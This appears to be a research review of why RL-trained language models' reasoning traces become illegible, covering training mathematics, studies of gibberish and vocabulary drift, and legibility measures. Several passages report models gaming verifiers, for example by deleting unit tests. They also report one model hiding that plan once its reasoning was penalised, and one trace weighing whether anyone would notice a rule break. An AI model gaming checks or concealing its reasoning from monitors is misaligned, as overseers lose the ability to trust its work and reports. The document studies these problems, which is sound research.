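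Besides readability, q(z) also omits validity and faithfulness. A readable trace can still be invalid, meaning that its steps don't derive the answer, or unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the computation behind the answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) that outcome rewards favour traces that help produce correct answers but don't enforce valid ones. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage faithful traces either (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*).

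### An example with two traces

Suppose that a model has only two possible traces for a problem, and a single logit for each. It writes gibberish with probability 0.1 and readable working with probability 0.9. The expected RLVR gradient on a trace's logit is the trace's probability multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the model's average success rate. With two traces, the gradient on the gibberish logit simplifies to

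π(gibberish) × π(readable) × (q(gibberish) − q(readable))

If the readable and gibberish traces both lead to the right answer 80% of the time, the expected RL gradient on the gibberish logit is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.8) = 0. If gibberish succeeds only 60% of the time, the gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.6 − 0.8) = −0.018. In both cases, SFT on the readable trace pushes the gibberish logit down by 0.1, the probability of the gibberish trace.

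| Success after gibberish | Success after readable working | RLVR push on gibberish | Push from SFT on the readable trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | −0.018 | −0.1 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.1 |
| 90% | 80% | +0.009 | −0.1 |

A real model chooses one token at a time rather than a whole trace, but the same formula holds each time it chooses a token if q is the average success rate of the rollouts that continue from that token. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the update but not the zero in the middle row, because traces with equal success rates have equal expected advantages.

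### SFT copies nonsense too

The −0.1 in the table comes from SFT penalising departure from the demonstration, not from any test for nonsense. If the demonstration is the gibberish trace, SFT pushes the gibberish logit up by 0.9 and the readable one down by 0.9. SFT also penalises a clear solution that differs from the demonstrated one.

The choice of demonstrations therefore matters a great deal. When Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on traces taken from unrelated problems, the models never wrote a valid trace. DeepSeek's developers built the SFT dataset for DeepSeek-R1 from the outputs of a model partway through reinforcement learning, and some of those outputs were chaotic and hard to read. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers kept only correct responses and also filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. If they had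 selected on correctness alone, SFT would have taught the next model to write unreadable traces too.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model's output, averaged over prompts. They prove that drift has no upper limit under RLVR with an outcome reward, but always has a finite one under SFT.

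In their first theorem, Sullivan and Koller treat any sequence of models whose success rate never falls as an RLVR run, even if no real optimiser would follow it. The theorem shows that the reward does not rule out extreme drift, but they are clear that it does not show that RLVR causes any.

The limit on drift can also be very large for SFT. The theorem's assumptions imply that drift is at most the model's initial loss on the demonstrations, multiplied by the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the demonstrations. This ratio is modest if the demonstrations resemble ordinary writing, but if they are gibberish, it is so large that the theorem barely limits drift.

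### How unreadable text can spread

A push of zero is not encouragement. If the expected update leaves gibberish alone, something else has to make it more common.

Gibberish may go unpenalised by luck. GRPO typically holds one advantage constant across a whole rollout, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes, so a meaningless phrase gets the same advantage as the rest of its rollout. In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two correct, that is +1.73 in a correct rollout and −0.58 in a wrong one. A phrase that has no effect on success will be in a correct rollout a quarter of the time, so its average advantage is 0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. The effects cancel over many groups but not within one, so the phrase's probability drifts randomly. With an outcome reward alone, the objective does not correct this drift.

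The second sum in the gradient could then make strange traces that arose by chance permanent. Whenever the model writes such a trace and answers correctly, training also makes that answer more likely after that trace. A trace the model writes often gets more of this training than a rare one. Gibberish that began with a 60% success rate might therefore reach 80%, where the reward no longer discourages it. This follows from the mathematics, but how much it matters in real training runs is an open question.

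*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an essay on an AI safety research forum, argues that much of a reasoning trace is left over from earlier training. In its main example, a model decides on loan applications and is rewarded for following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. Early in training, a trace might discuss the applicant's income and happen to end in the right decision, so training reinforces the discussion of income along with the decision. Later the model learns to apply the rule without writing it down. The discussion of income is then useless, but the reward doesn't penalise it.

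Two results support this account. The trained model followed the hidden rule in 99.5% of cases when it could write its reasoning first. When forced to answer immediately, it still followed the rule in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. The essay attributes the lost accuracy to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but we would also expect a drop of 18 to 26 percentage points if the model still relied partly on the trace.

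For the other result, the experimenters tried many hidden rules and measured, before training, whether mentioning the relevant factor correlated with correct decisions. Training tended to make the model mention the factor more often when the correlation was positive and less often when it was negative. For example, if the rule was to approve applicants with negative net income, a model that mentioned income would usually draw the sensible conclusion, which was wrong under that rule. Traces that ignored income, or dwelt on the applicant's master's degree, led to correct decisions more often. Training can therefore favour irrelevant text when correct decisions tend to follow it.

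*CWM* (2025), Meta's report on an open model for programming, describes a similar process in a large training run. Gibberish became rarer at the start of reinforcement learning because it usually led to lower rewards. It could increase again later, when some rollouts containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them. This happened especially in software engineering tasks, where a rollout could run to 131,000 tokens and a single reward at the end applied to every token.

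The CWM developers then discarded any rollout containing a token that was both rare in general and very improbable in context, with a probability below about one in a million. This stopped the increase. However, the filter catches only rare, improbable tokens, so it would miss a strange phrase made of common words, or one that the model had already learned to produce with high probability.

Length penalties, by contrast, change the expected push itself. Suppose the developers subtract 0.0005 from the reward for each token. A readable trace of 200 tokens then loses 0.10, and a shorthand version of 100 tokens loses 0.05. If both lead to the right answer 80% of the time and the model currently uses shorthand 10% of the time, the push on the shorthand logit is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 = +0.0045. The penalty would favour shorthand until its success rate fell to 75%.

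The same penalty would remove gibberish that makes a trace longer. The vestigial-reasoning essay accepts that it would probably eliminate most useless text, but advises against it because it would also reward the model for packing more reasoning into fewer tokens, possibly in a form that people cannot read. Some compression may happen without an explicit penalty. The essay notes that an OpenAI model began to leave out words such as "the" and "is", and speculates that this happened because long traces had sometimes run out of space or time and so earned no reward.

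### What keeps traces readable

However, a model begins reinforcement learning with a strong habit of writing ordinary language, learned from pretraining. RLVR can reinforce only what the model writes. R1-Zero's training run used about 5.3 million rollouts, so a phrase with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in a rollout would probably never have appeared unless other changes had first made it more likely.

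Even when gibberish helps, it becomes common slowly if the model rarely writes it at first. If the model writes gibberish in one attempt in a thousand, and those attempts succeed 90% of the time, compared with 80% for attempts with readable working, the gradient on the logit for gibberish is only about 0.0001. If the model wrote it in one attempt in ten, with the same success rates, the gradient would be 0.009.

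Sampling settings also affect how much strange text enters training. A higher temperature makes the model draw improbable tokens more often. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 for the second stage of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text then.

The reward itself discourages gibberish that reduces accuracy, as in the first row of the table and early in CWM's training. This effect is strongest on problems where the model needs clear intermediate steps. It disappears if the model can find the answer without them, or if it has learned a private notation that works just as well.

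Sullivan and Koller suggest that a model's existing habits protect readability mainly on tasks it can already do. There, RLVR can simply make the successful behaviour more frequent. On a new kind of task, the model has to find new behaviour, and it may develop new ways of writing in the process.

They tested this idea on GSM8K with three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, training each five times with SFT and five times with DAPO. To measure readability, they showed other language models progressively longer portions of each trace, without the question, and asked them to predict the trained model's answer. For the Llama and Gemma models, the RLVR traces were harder to follow than the SFT traces, even when both methods reached similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

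Qwen was also the model that could already do much of the task. Before training, its last answer, which determined the reward, was correct on 20% of problems. On another 41%, its first answer was correct, but it then wrote and answered further questions. RLVR raised its accuracy to 79%, and Sullivan and Koller attribute around two-thirds of that gain to learning to stop after the first answer. Learning to stop could explain less than a third of the gains for Llama (from 2% to 23%) and Gemma (from 1% to 12%).

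This pattern fits the hypothesis, but it rests on three models, and Qwen may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to how new the task was. The measure also counts a trace as hard to follow if it is in plain English but skips steps. These problems do not as easily explain another finding, that separate RLVR runs from the same Llama or Gemma model produced traces that were less intelligible to one another than those of separate SFT runs. We would expect this if chance determined the direction of drift.

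### What a KL penalty costs unusual text

A KL penalty is the most general way to hold a model's wording in place, because it charges for any departure from the reference model, whether or not the departure affects the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual estimate for one token as

β × (log p − log p₀)

where p and p₀ are again the token's probabilities under the trained model and the reference model.

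Suppose 50 strange tokens are each about 148 (e⁵) times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, so that each has a log-probability difference of 5. With β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the total penalty is 50 × 5 × 0.001 = 0.25. A correct answer has a reward of 1, so subtracting the penalty from the reward would cancel a 25-point advantage in success rate. In the two-trace example with equal success rates, it would change the push on gibberish from 0 to about −0.0225, slightly stronger than the push from a 20-point loss of accuracy.

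In practice the protection can be much weaker. As Lambert explains, GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Its usual version changes each token's weight by β(p₀/p − 1), which reduces the weight of each of these 50 tokens by about 0.001, while advantages are often around 1. The reduction would hardly change if the tokens were a billion times less likely under the reference model. The exact KL penalty, by contrast, grows without limit on tokens that are nearly impossible under the reference model. *CARE-RFT* (2026) criticises this growth because it can also prevent a model from learning useful new ways to reason.

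DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the current model every 400 steps. Each replacement removed the penalty on the text the model had come to prefer. The penalty therefore limited how quickly the model's language could change, but not how much it could change over 10,400 steps.

Many recipes now leave the penalty out:

- DAPO removes it, as *Sparse but Critical* (2026) notes.
- *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its removal as common practice and reports that this did not cause over-optimisation or unstable training.
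- CWM's developers found it unnecessary once they had raised the upper clipping limit.
- VeriFree omits it, which also saves the memory needed for a reference model.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) takes an intermediate position. It corrected the GRPO estimate so that its average gradient matches that of the true divergence, and it varied the penalty's strength by domain. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better. *CARE-RFT* likewise found larger gains on MATH without the standard penalty. These results are good reasons to drop the penalty if the aim is a higher score, but accuracy and stability are weak evidence of whether people can still read the traces.

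Sullivan and Koller's third theorem is that any limit on language drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. This appears to make the trade-off unavoidable, and they infer that developers may have to accept less readable traces to advance.

The proof does not support such a strong conclusion. Its definition of drift covers the answer as well as the trace, and the best possible model always gives the answer most likely to be correct. Because people sometimes give wrong answers, a model that never did would be infinitely far from human language by this definition, even if it explained every step in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers. They argue that on problems people usually get wrong, a model with humanlike traces would have to follow wrong reasoning with right answers, which would change what the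 reasoning means. But a model could instead write correct, readable reasoning that people rarely produce.

The available experiment suggests that rewarding a model for keeping to one language lowers its performance only slightly. During its first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 received an additional reward equal to the proportion of words in its trace that were in the target language. DeepSeek tested this reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. The reward kept the language consistent, whereas the model otherwise mixed languages more as training went on. Performance was about the same in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. However, the reward only checks which language the words are in, so it would not detect nonsense written entirely in the target language.

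### Rewarding the steps

The most direct remedy is a process reward, which scores the individual steps of the trace. In the two-trace example, suppose the judge of these steps scores gibberish 0.2 lower than readable working. Even with equal success rates, the push on gibberish becomes 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.018, the same as if gibberish lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points.

The training recipes that established RLVR, used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, relied mainly on outcome rewards, as Puduppully and colleagues note. DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing R1 but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions from its report, lists the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned judge also brought the same problems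 of reward hacking and retraining that had discouraged DeepSeek from using learned reward models in general.

These objections apply most strongly to judging whether a step is correct. Readability is easier to judge, and a process reward could in principle test only that. But a model can learn to pass such a test with fluent, uninformative text that has little to do with its answer.

Penalising the trace can change what the model writes without removing the bad behaviour. The vestigial-reasoning essay describes an example from OpenAI's experiments with programming tasks, where the model could earn the reward by deleting the unit tests. When only the outcome was rewarded, the model stated this plan openly and briefly. When OpenAI added a penalty for stating such plans, the model wrote a long and apparently sincere attempt at the problem, hinted only vaguely at its plan at the end, and deleted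 the tests anyway.

DeepSeek-R1's final training included some supervision of whole traces. For general requests, the safety reward applied to both the reasoning and the final summary, while the helpfulness reward applied only to the summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

### When the verifier accepts wrong work

An outcome reward also doesn't distinguish between doing a task and merely passing its check. This is worse than leaving gibberish unpenalised, because training can reward the fault more than the correct behaviour. Suppose a model writes a program that does the task 90% of the time and one that exploits the tests 10% of the time. If the first kind passes in 80% of cases and the exploit always passes, the push towards the exploit is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.0 − 0.8) = +0.018.

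*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes such exploits in verifiers that run only the tests the model can see, or that accept printed output as proof that a program works. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists models that overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions or ended a program early. It also studies a subtler exploit, in which RLVR-trained models were meant to infer a general rule from labelled examples but produced outputs that satisfied the checker without inferring the rule.

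*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measured the effect by tracking a language model's reward from an imperfect verifier and the true correctness of its answers during training. The reward rose while correctness fell. A correction intended to reduce this kind of exploitation reversed the trend, which is good evidence that the wrongly accepted answers caused the decline.

Researchers disagree about where such behaviour comes from, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) summarises both positions. Some studies find RLVR robust to faulty verifiers. In one, models trained with errors in up to 20% of verdicts performed within one point of those trained with a clean verifier. Another suggests that a trained model's wrong programs are ones its base model already wrote. Other studies find that RLVR amplifies exploits, including some that began with a tiny amount of contaminated training data.

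Much of this conflict may come from the difference between random and systematic errors. Suppose a verifier randomly fails 10% of correct answers and passes 10% of wrong ones. The expected rewards for correct and wrong answers are 0.9 and 0.1, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.8. In the two-trace example, a push of −0.018 becomes −0.0144. Learning slows but keeps the same direction. A systematic error is different because the model can repeatedly produce a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. The findings about base models are also compatible with amplification, since the model has to write an exploit at least once before RLVR can make it common.

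A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a language-model judge, with penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every setting. A learned judge has more weaknesses than a well-written program, so the result may not fully apply to RLVR. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* instead proposes fuzzing the verifier before training, which means automatically testing it with many unusual outputs to find the wrong ones it accepts.

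## How often do trained models write unreadable reasoning?

Completely unreadable text is rare in the reasoning traces that outsiders have been able to inspect. Milder departures from ordinary language are more common, such as mixed languages, clipped notes and familiar words used with unfamiliar meanings. One study of 14 models found a lot of gibberish, but at least some of it probably came from a faulty copy of one model. Outsiders cannot measure the rate for the leading closed models because their developers usually release only summaries.

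### Language mixing in R1-Zero

R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without any demonstrations, occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single trace. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model's pretraining on several languages, mainly these two. While training R1, DeepSeek saw mixing most often when the prompts came in several languages. Someone who reads both languages could still follow such a trace, so this is a milder fault than gibberish.

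Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward also changed R1-Zero's vocabulary without making it harder to read. The developers counted ten words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold during training, though no part of the reward was based on these words. The model hardly ever wrote "wait" at first, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000.

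DeepSeek began R1's training with SFT on thousands of demonstrations in a conversational style, then added the reward for keeping to one language. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same demonstrations grew less consistent in its language without this reward, so a readable starting point was evidently not enough. The reward slightly reduced programming performance, but DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer to read the resulting text, and it kept the reward in the second stage of R1's reinforcement learning.

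### Jose's study of 14 models

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose compared the reasoning traces of 14 models. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond three times each. Jose removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder. GPT-4o then gave each trace an illegibility score.

R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters in their reasoning, then returned to coherent prose in their final answers. Their mean scores were 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1 and 3.78 for QwQ. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible. Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to write less legible traces, and legibility fell on harder questions.

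Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped models reach correct answers, by cutting traces off at a legibility threshold and making models answer from what came before. Accuracy fell by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible parts contribute to performance. But cutting a trace short also removes any readable reasoning that would have followed, and a model that has to answer partway through a problem will often fail whether or not the missing text was legible.

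Jose also compared 100 answers to each of 100 questions. Overall, more legible traces were hardly more likely to end in a correct answer, although on many individual questions accuracy either rose or fell as legibility increased. If the same pattern held during training, an outcome reward would do little overall to make traces more or less legible. Jose did not settle on a cause of the illegibility but discussed several possibilities, including hidden messages, useless text left over from earlier training, and other side effects of training.

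### A rerun with a different host

DeepSeek has published R1's parameters, so many companies host copies of it, not all equally well. In Jose's experiment, every R1 request went to a single host, Targon. A rerun in 2026 used Jose's code, questions and judge, but sent the questions to another host, Novita.

| R1's results | Jose's run (Targon) | Rerun (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
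| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the rerun scored above 5, and only three scored exactly 5. The percentages for Jose's run come from the published data. The paper reports a somewhat higher share of very illegible traces (29.4% scored 7 or more), which the rerun could not reproduce from that data. Both shares are far above the rerun's, which was zero.

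The difference in accuracy suggests that Targon's copy was at fault. Of the 60 traces from Targon that scored 7 or more, 42 ended in a wrong answer. On the questions where the three original traces averaged at least 7, Targon's copy was wrong 78% of the time and Novita's 48%. Both copies answered the same questions, so difficulty alone cannot explain the gap. The exact fault is unknown, because both hosts appear to have stored the parameters at the same reduced precision. A comparison with DeepSeek's own copy would be better, but DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its service.

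Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results, leaving some of the paper's claims without good evidence. Jose added that checking each host's accuracy first would have exposed the problem. Jose still defends the finding that models get some use out of illegible reasoning, and suspects, with low confidence, that the QwQ results depend less on the host.

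Jose also pointed out that illegible text can help a model even when the model could have written readable reasoning that helped more. The rerun does not rule this out. It shows that a copy of R1 that wrote readable traces did better, but it does not show that the other copy would have done just as well without its illegible text.

The rerun covered only R1, so it is unclear whether the scores for the other 13 models would hold up under a similar check. However, a separate search, which involved reading hundreds of traces from several open models, also found no unintelligible reasoning under ordinary conditions.

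GPT-4o's judgments are also open to doubt. It gave a score of 3 or more to a third of the rerun's traces, but a person who looked through them found none meaningfully illegible. Other readers have told Jose that the judge gave high scores to text that was legible but hard to follow. Jose considers this a smaller problem than the hosting. It could still explain part of the link between illegibility scores and question difficulty, because reasoning about a hard question is usually harder to follow even in plain English.

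### What legibility measures capture

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that researchers disagree about what legibility is. Some ask people whether they can interpret a reasoning trace. Others ask a language model whether a person could follow the trace or, as Jose did, whether it contains meaningless text. Legibility can also mean how easily a weak model catches a strong model's wrong answers.

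A clear trace can also leave out steps that the reader needs. For the bakery problem, "There are 73 rolls left" is readable but gives no reasoning. Some researchers therefore measure legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the trace contains everything the model needed to reach its answer.

Roytburg and colleagues propose a measure called transfer utility, which depends on both. They take a trace that led to a correct answer, cut it at successive points and give each opening portion to a much weaker model. The weaker model can continue for up to 1,024 tokens before it has to answer. First-order transfer utility is its average accuracy over all the cutting points. For example, if the weaker model is right 20% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after the whole trace, first-order transfer utility is 50%.

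A trace that opened with the answer would score very well on this average without explaining anything. A second score therefore measures how evenly the help is spread. Let h(x) be the share of traces for which the weak model first answers correctly at point x, and let N be the number of points. Second-order transfer utility is

−Σ h(x) log h(x) / log N

This is 0 if the weak model always succeeds first at the same point, and 1 if every point is equally likely.

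The experiment covered 84,396 traces from 12 open models on problems from MATH, GPQA and the logic puzzles of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The weak readers were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B. The table shows 7 of the 12 models, where rank 1 is the best.

| Model | Accuracy | First-order rank | Second-order rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 |
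| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 3 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 |

Across the 12 models, accuracy has only a moderate negative correlation with first-order utility (−0.39). Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer utility, which is true of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, also among the four most accurate, rank first and third on the first-order score.

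Length matters more, with a correlation of +0.68. OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716 tokens per trace on average, compared with 686 for Gemma-3-12B, and a longer trace has more room for steps that a weak reader needs. But length does not fully explain the ranking, which changed only moderately after an adjustment for length and held up well when the researchers counted only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared.

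R1 and QwQ rank third and fourth here, yet they were among the least legible models in Jose's study. The two results are compatible because Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved, whereas Jose made hard questions harder. A weak model can also use the good steps in a trace even if other parts are illegible. The hosting problem may also have made R1 look much less legible in Jose's study than it is.

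Whether a trace is legible also depends on how much the reader knows, since a small model can recheck arithmetic but cannot work out a chemistry fact it never learned. Roytburg and colleagues asked small models to judge whether traces were correct. In mathematics, models that ranked higher on first-order utility produced traces that were much easier to check. When Phi-3-Mini judged traces with a planted error, the correlation between first-order utility and the share of its error reports that were right was +0.90. On science questions, this relationship disappeared after adjusting for length.

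Among traces with correct answers, scores from two ordinary learned reward models and one that grades individual steps were almost uncorrelated with transfer utility, so developers who want traces that a weaker reader can use would have to reward that quality specifically. The study had no human readers, so we don't know how closely its rankings match what people find readable.

### Odd words in OpenAI's traces

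OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, has the strangest reasoning traces of any well-known model. In March 2026, OpenAI published excerpts from a version of o3 that had gone through part of its reinforcement learning for capabilities but no safety training. In one, the model reasons about whether anyone would notice if it broke a rule against using code, and writes that "still using code to compute is parted of conversation". It also refers to itself as "Myself". These passages are not ordinary English, but a patient reader can work out most of them.

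The words "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" appear far more often in o3's reasoning traces than in general web text, sometimes in passages where the reasoning has broken down. A researcher who worked on these traces reports that the unusual words were more common on science questions than in tests of the model's alignment, so they are not limited to prompts about deception or oversight.

Other words took a lot of manual reading to detect because they were ordinary words whose meaning had changed. OpenAI found that the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early in training, but later used them more often and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever might be grading or observing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noticed something similar in GPT-5, which seemed to use "Redwood", from the safety organisation Redwood Research, for nearly anything to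 do with AI safety or testing.

Changes of meaning are harder to detect than gibberish. A sentence about "watchers" is grammatical and entirely in English, so it would pass DeepSeek's language reward and CWM's filter for improbable tokens. It would probably also pass a language-model judge used to detect meaningless text. A reader can misunderstand the trace without noticing anything wrong.

The best-known oddity in the released o3's reasoning is repetition, in strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Safety training seems to have been largely responsible. After the capability training, OpenAI fine-tuned o3 directly on traces that reason about its safety rules. The researcher who worked on the traces reports that extreme repetition was almost absent before this stage and common after it. No published experiment isolates the cause, but the report is still a reason not to assume that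 RLVR always makes traces less readable or that SFT always repairs them.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a later programming model, switches to other scripts more often. According to OpenAI's system card, the safety laboratory Apollo Research found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context as substitutes for English ones. They were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops.

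That is a 34-fold increase over GPT-5, but a trace with one foreign word in every 180 tokens is still mostly readable. The count also leaves out English words with altered meanings, so it would be zero for the passage about "parted of conversation".

By September 2026, the main change was shorter traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's traces reveal less about its behaviour than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference comes from short traces that leave out or weaken the relevant evidence, and Astra also produces empty or nearly empty traces more often. When traces of equal length are compared, the gap largely closes in several tests.

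Less clear wording played a smaller part. In one test, the models faced programming tasks they could not complete within the rules. Sol tended to state openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary modular code. OpenAI calls Astra's wording "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible" and does not think it was necessarily deliberate.

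Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing a trace. Results from the British government's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This ability could reduce the model's need to write out intermediate steps, which is one of the few things that keep traces informative. It would explain short traces better than strange ones, since a model that doesn't need a step can skip it instead of writing it in unreadable language.

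### What developers have done to the traces

Comparisons between companies are less useful because they have trained their models differently. Several developers have trained on the reasoning traces themselves, often in ways they have only partly described.

| Model | What is known about training on its traces |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A reward for the layout of the trace, none for its content |
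| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT on readable demonstrations, a reward for keeping to one language, and a safety reward that covered the trace |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | A penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language |
| OpenAI o3 | SFT on traces during safety training, after reinforcement learning for capabilities |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of traces took place |
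| Claude models before 4.5 | Direct rewards for the content of traces |
| Claude 4.5 and later | No intended rewards for traces, but SFT on traces from earlier Claude models |

Anthropic also mistakenly let the grader see the reasoning traces in some training episodes for several recent Claude models. Google and xAI have disclosed too little about Gemini and Grok for outsiders to know what pressure training put on their traces.

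The Claude models' traces may therefore have been readable in Jose's study because developers trained them to be, so the models' good results don't show that traces stay readable when developers reward only answers. We also can't assume that such training always helps, given what seems to have happened to o3. The effect of Anthropic's mistake is especially hard to assess because the grader received the traces without instructions on how to use them.

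### Is drift the default?

Researchers who have read many of these traces disagree about what would happen if developers did nothing to keep them readable. Some expect language to drift by default. When no one needs to read a model's reasoning, there is little to keep its words to their usual meanings, and its traces may come to resemble notes that make sense only to the person who wrote them. The changing vocabulary of o3 supports this view, as does the return of gibberish in the CWM run, since a different company trained that model. When a trace is very readable, these researchers ask what the developer did to it.

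Others regard o3 as the exception, because traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek are much closer to ordinary English, even though some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. They suspect that o3's traces started out in a poor style or that something went wrong in its training. They think a good initial style can survive reinforcement learning, and that the odd text looks too useless to be a sign of advanced thought. In one trace, an OpenAI model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before continuing.

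They also doubt that each OpenAI model with strange reasoning counts as new evidence. If OpenAI used o3's traces to prepare GPT-5 for reinforcement learning, GPT-5 could have inherited the vocabulary from o3. This is a guess, but developers often reuse traces this way, and it would make one unlucky training run look like a trend.

Evidence from finished models can hardly settle the question, because people who expect drift can attribute readable traces to an undisclosed intervention, and people who blame faulty training can use it to explain every unreadable trace. Both groups now agree that o3's repeated words serve no useful function, but they still dispute whether a model trained only on outcomes will gradually change what its words mean.

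Length penalties might also make reasoning unreadable, since a model could respond by inventing a compressed language. At first glance, DeepSeek V3.2 seems to do this. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, its traces begin in nearly complete sentences. Later it drops verbs such as "is" and "are", leaves out the spaces after commas and shortens the animals' names.

But the abbreviations don't save tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each in the model's vocabulary, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two each. "Cat", "Ct", "Bird" and "Bd" are all one token. One later passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the full words restored, so the abbreviations probably didn't arise because training optimised for length. It's more likely that the model is imitating people's hurried notes, since "Dg" is quicker for a person to write than "Dog".

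The occasional Chinese in V3.2's traces supports the same conclusion. Much of it makes sense in context, such as 至少 ("at least") in the middle of an English sentence. In another trace, the model wrote 到 where the phrase required 道. Both characters are pronounced dào, and people who type Chinese by sound often confuse them. The model doesn't type by sound, so it presumably learned the mistake from human writing.

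These examples are good evidence that V3.2, at least, has not developed an efficient new language. They do not rule out drift, which can happen without saving tokens or improving answers. DeepSeek's experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model partly fits each account. The model's language changed despite the readable demonstrations, but it moved towards a mixture of human languages that the model could already write.

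## Does the reasoning text have to make sense for the answer to be right?

The reasoning text does not always have to make sense for the answer to be right. In controlled experiments, models have reached right answers after writing text that was invalid, partly scrambled, taken from other problems or made up only of dots. The content matters more when a problem needs a long chain of steps, each using the result of the one before. Researchers still disagree about whether the reasoning text of the largest models records how those models reach their answers.

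### Four properties of a trace

A trace can be legible, valid (its steps derive the answer), faithful (it reflects the computation behind the answer) and useful (writing it makes the model more likely to answer correctly). The table shows how a trace can have some of these properties without the others in the bakery problem, where the right answer is 73.

| Text before the answer "73" | What happens inside the model | Legible | Valid | Faithful | Useful |
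|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 12 = 168. 168 − 95 = 73. | It works out each number as it writes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 14 × 12 = 168. 168 − 95 = 73. | It had settled on 73 before writing anything | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 14 × 12 = 158. 158 − 95 = 73. | It finds 168, miswrites it and subtracts from 168 anyway | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| A row of dots | It calculates while it processes the dots | No | No | No | Yes |

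A program can test validity if traces follow a strict format, and researchers can test usefulness by comparing accuracy with and without the trace. Faithfulness is harder to establish because it requires evidence about what happens inside the model.

### Mazes solved after the wrong trace

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid, because a program can check every step of the reasoning. Each training example contained a maze, a log of A\* (a standard search algorithm) exploring it, and the path it found. The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch on 500,000 examples. A checker replayed each log that a model wrote and rejected it if it contained an illegal step, such as entering a wall.

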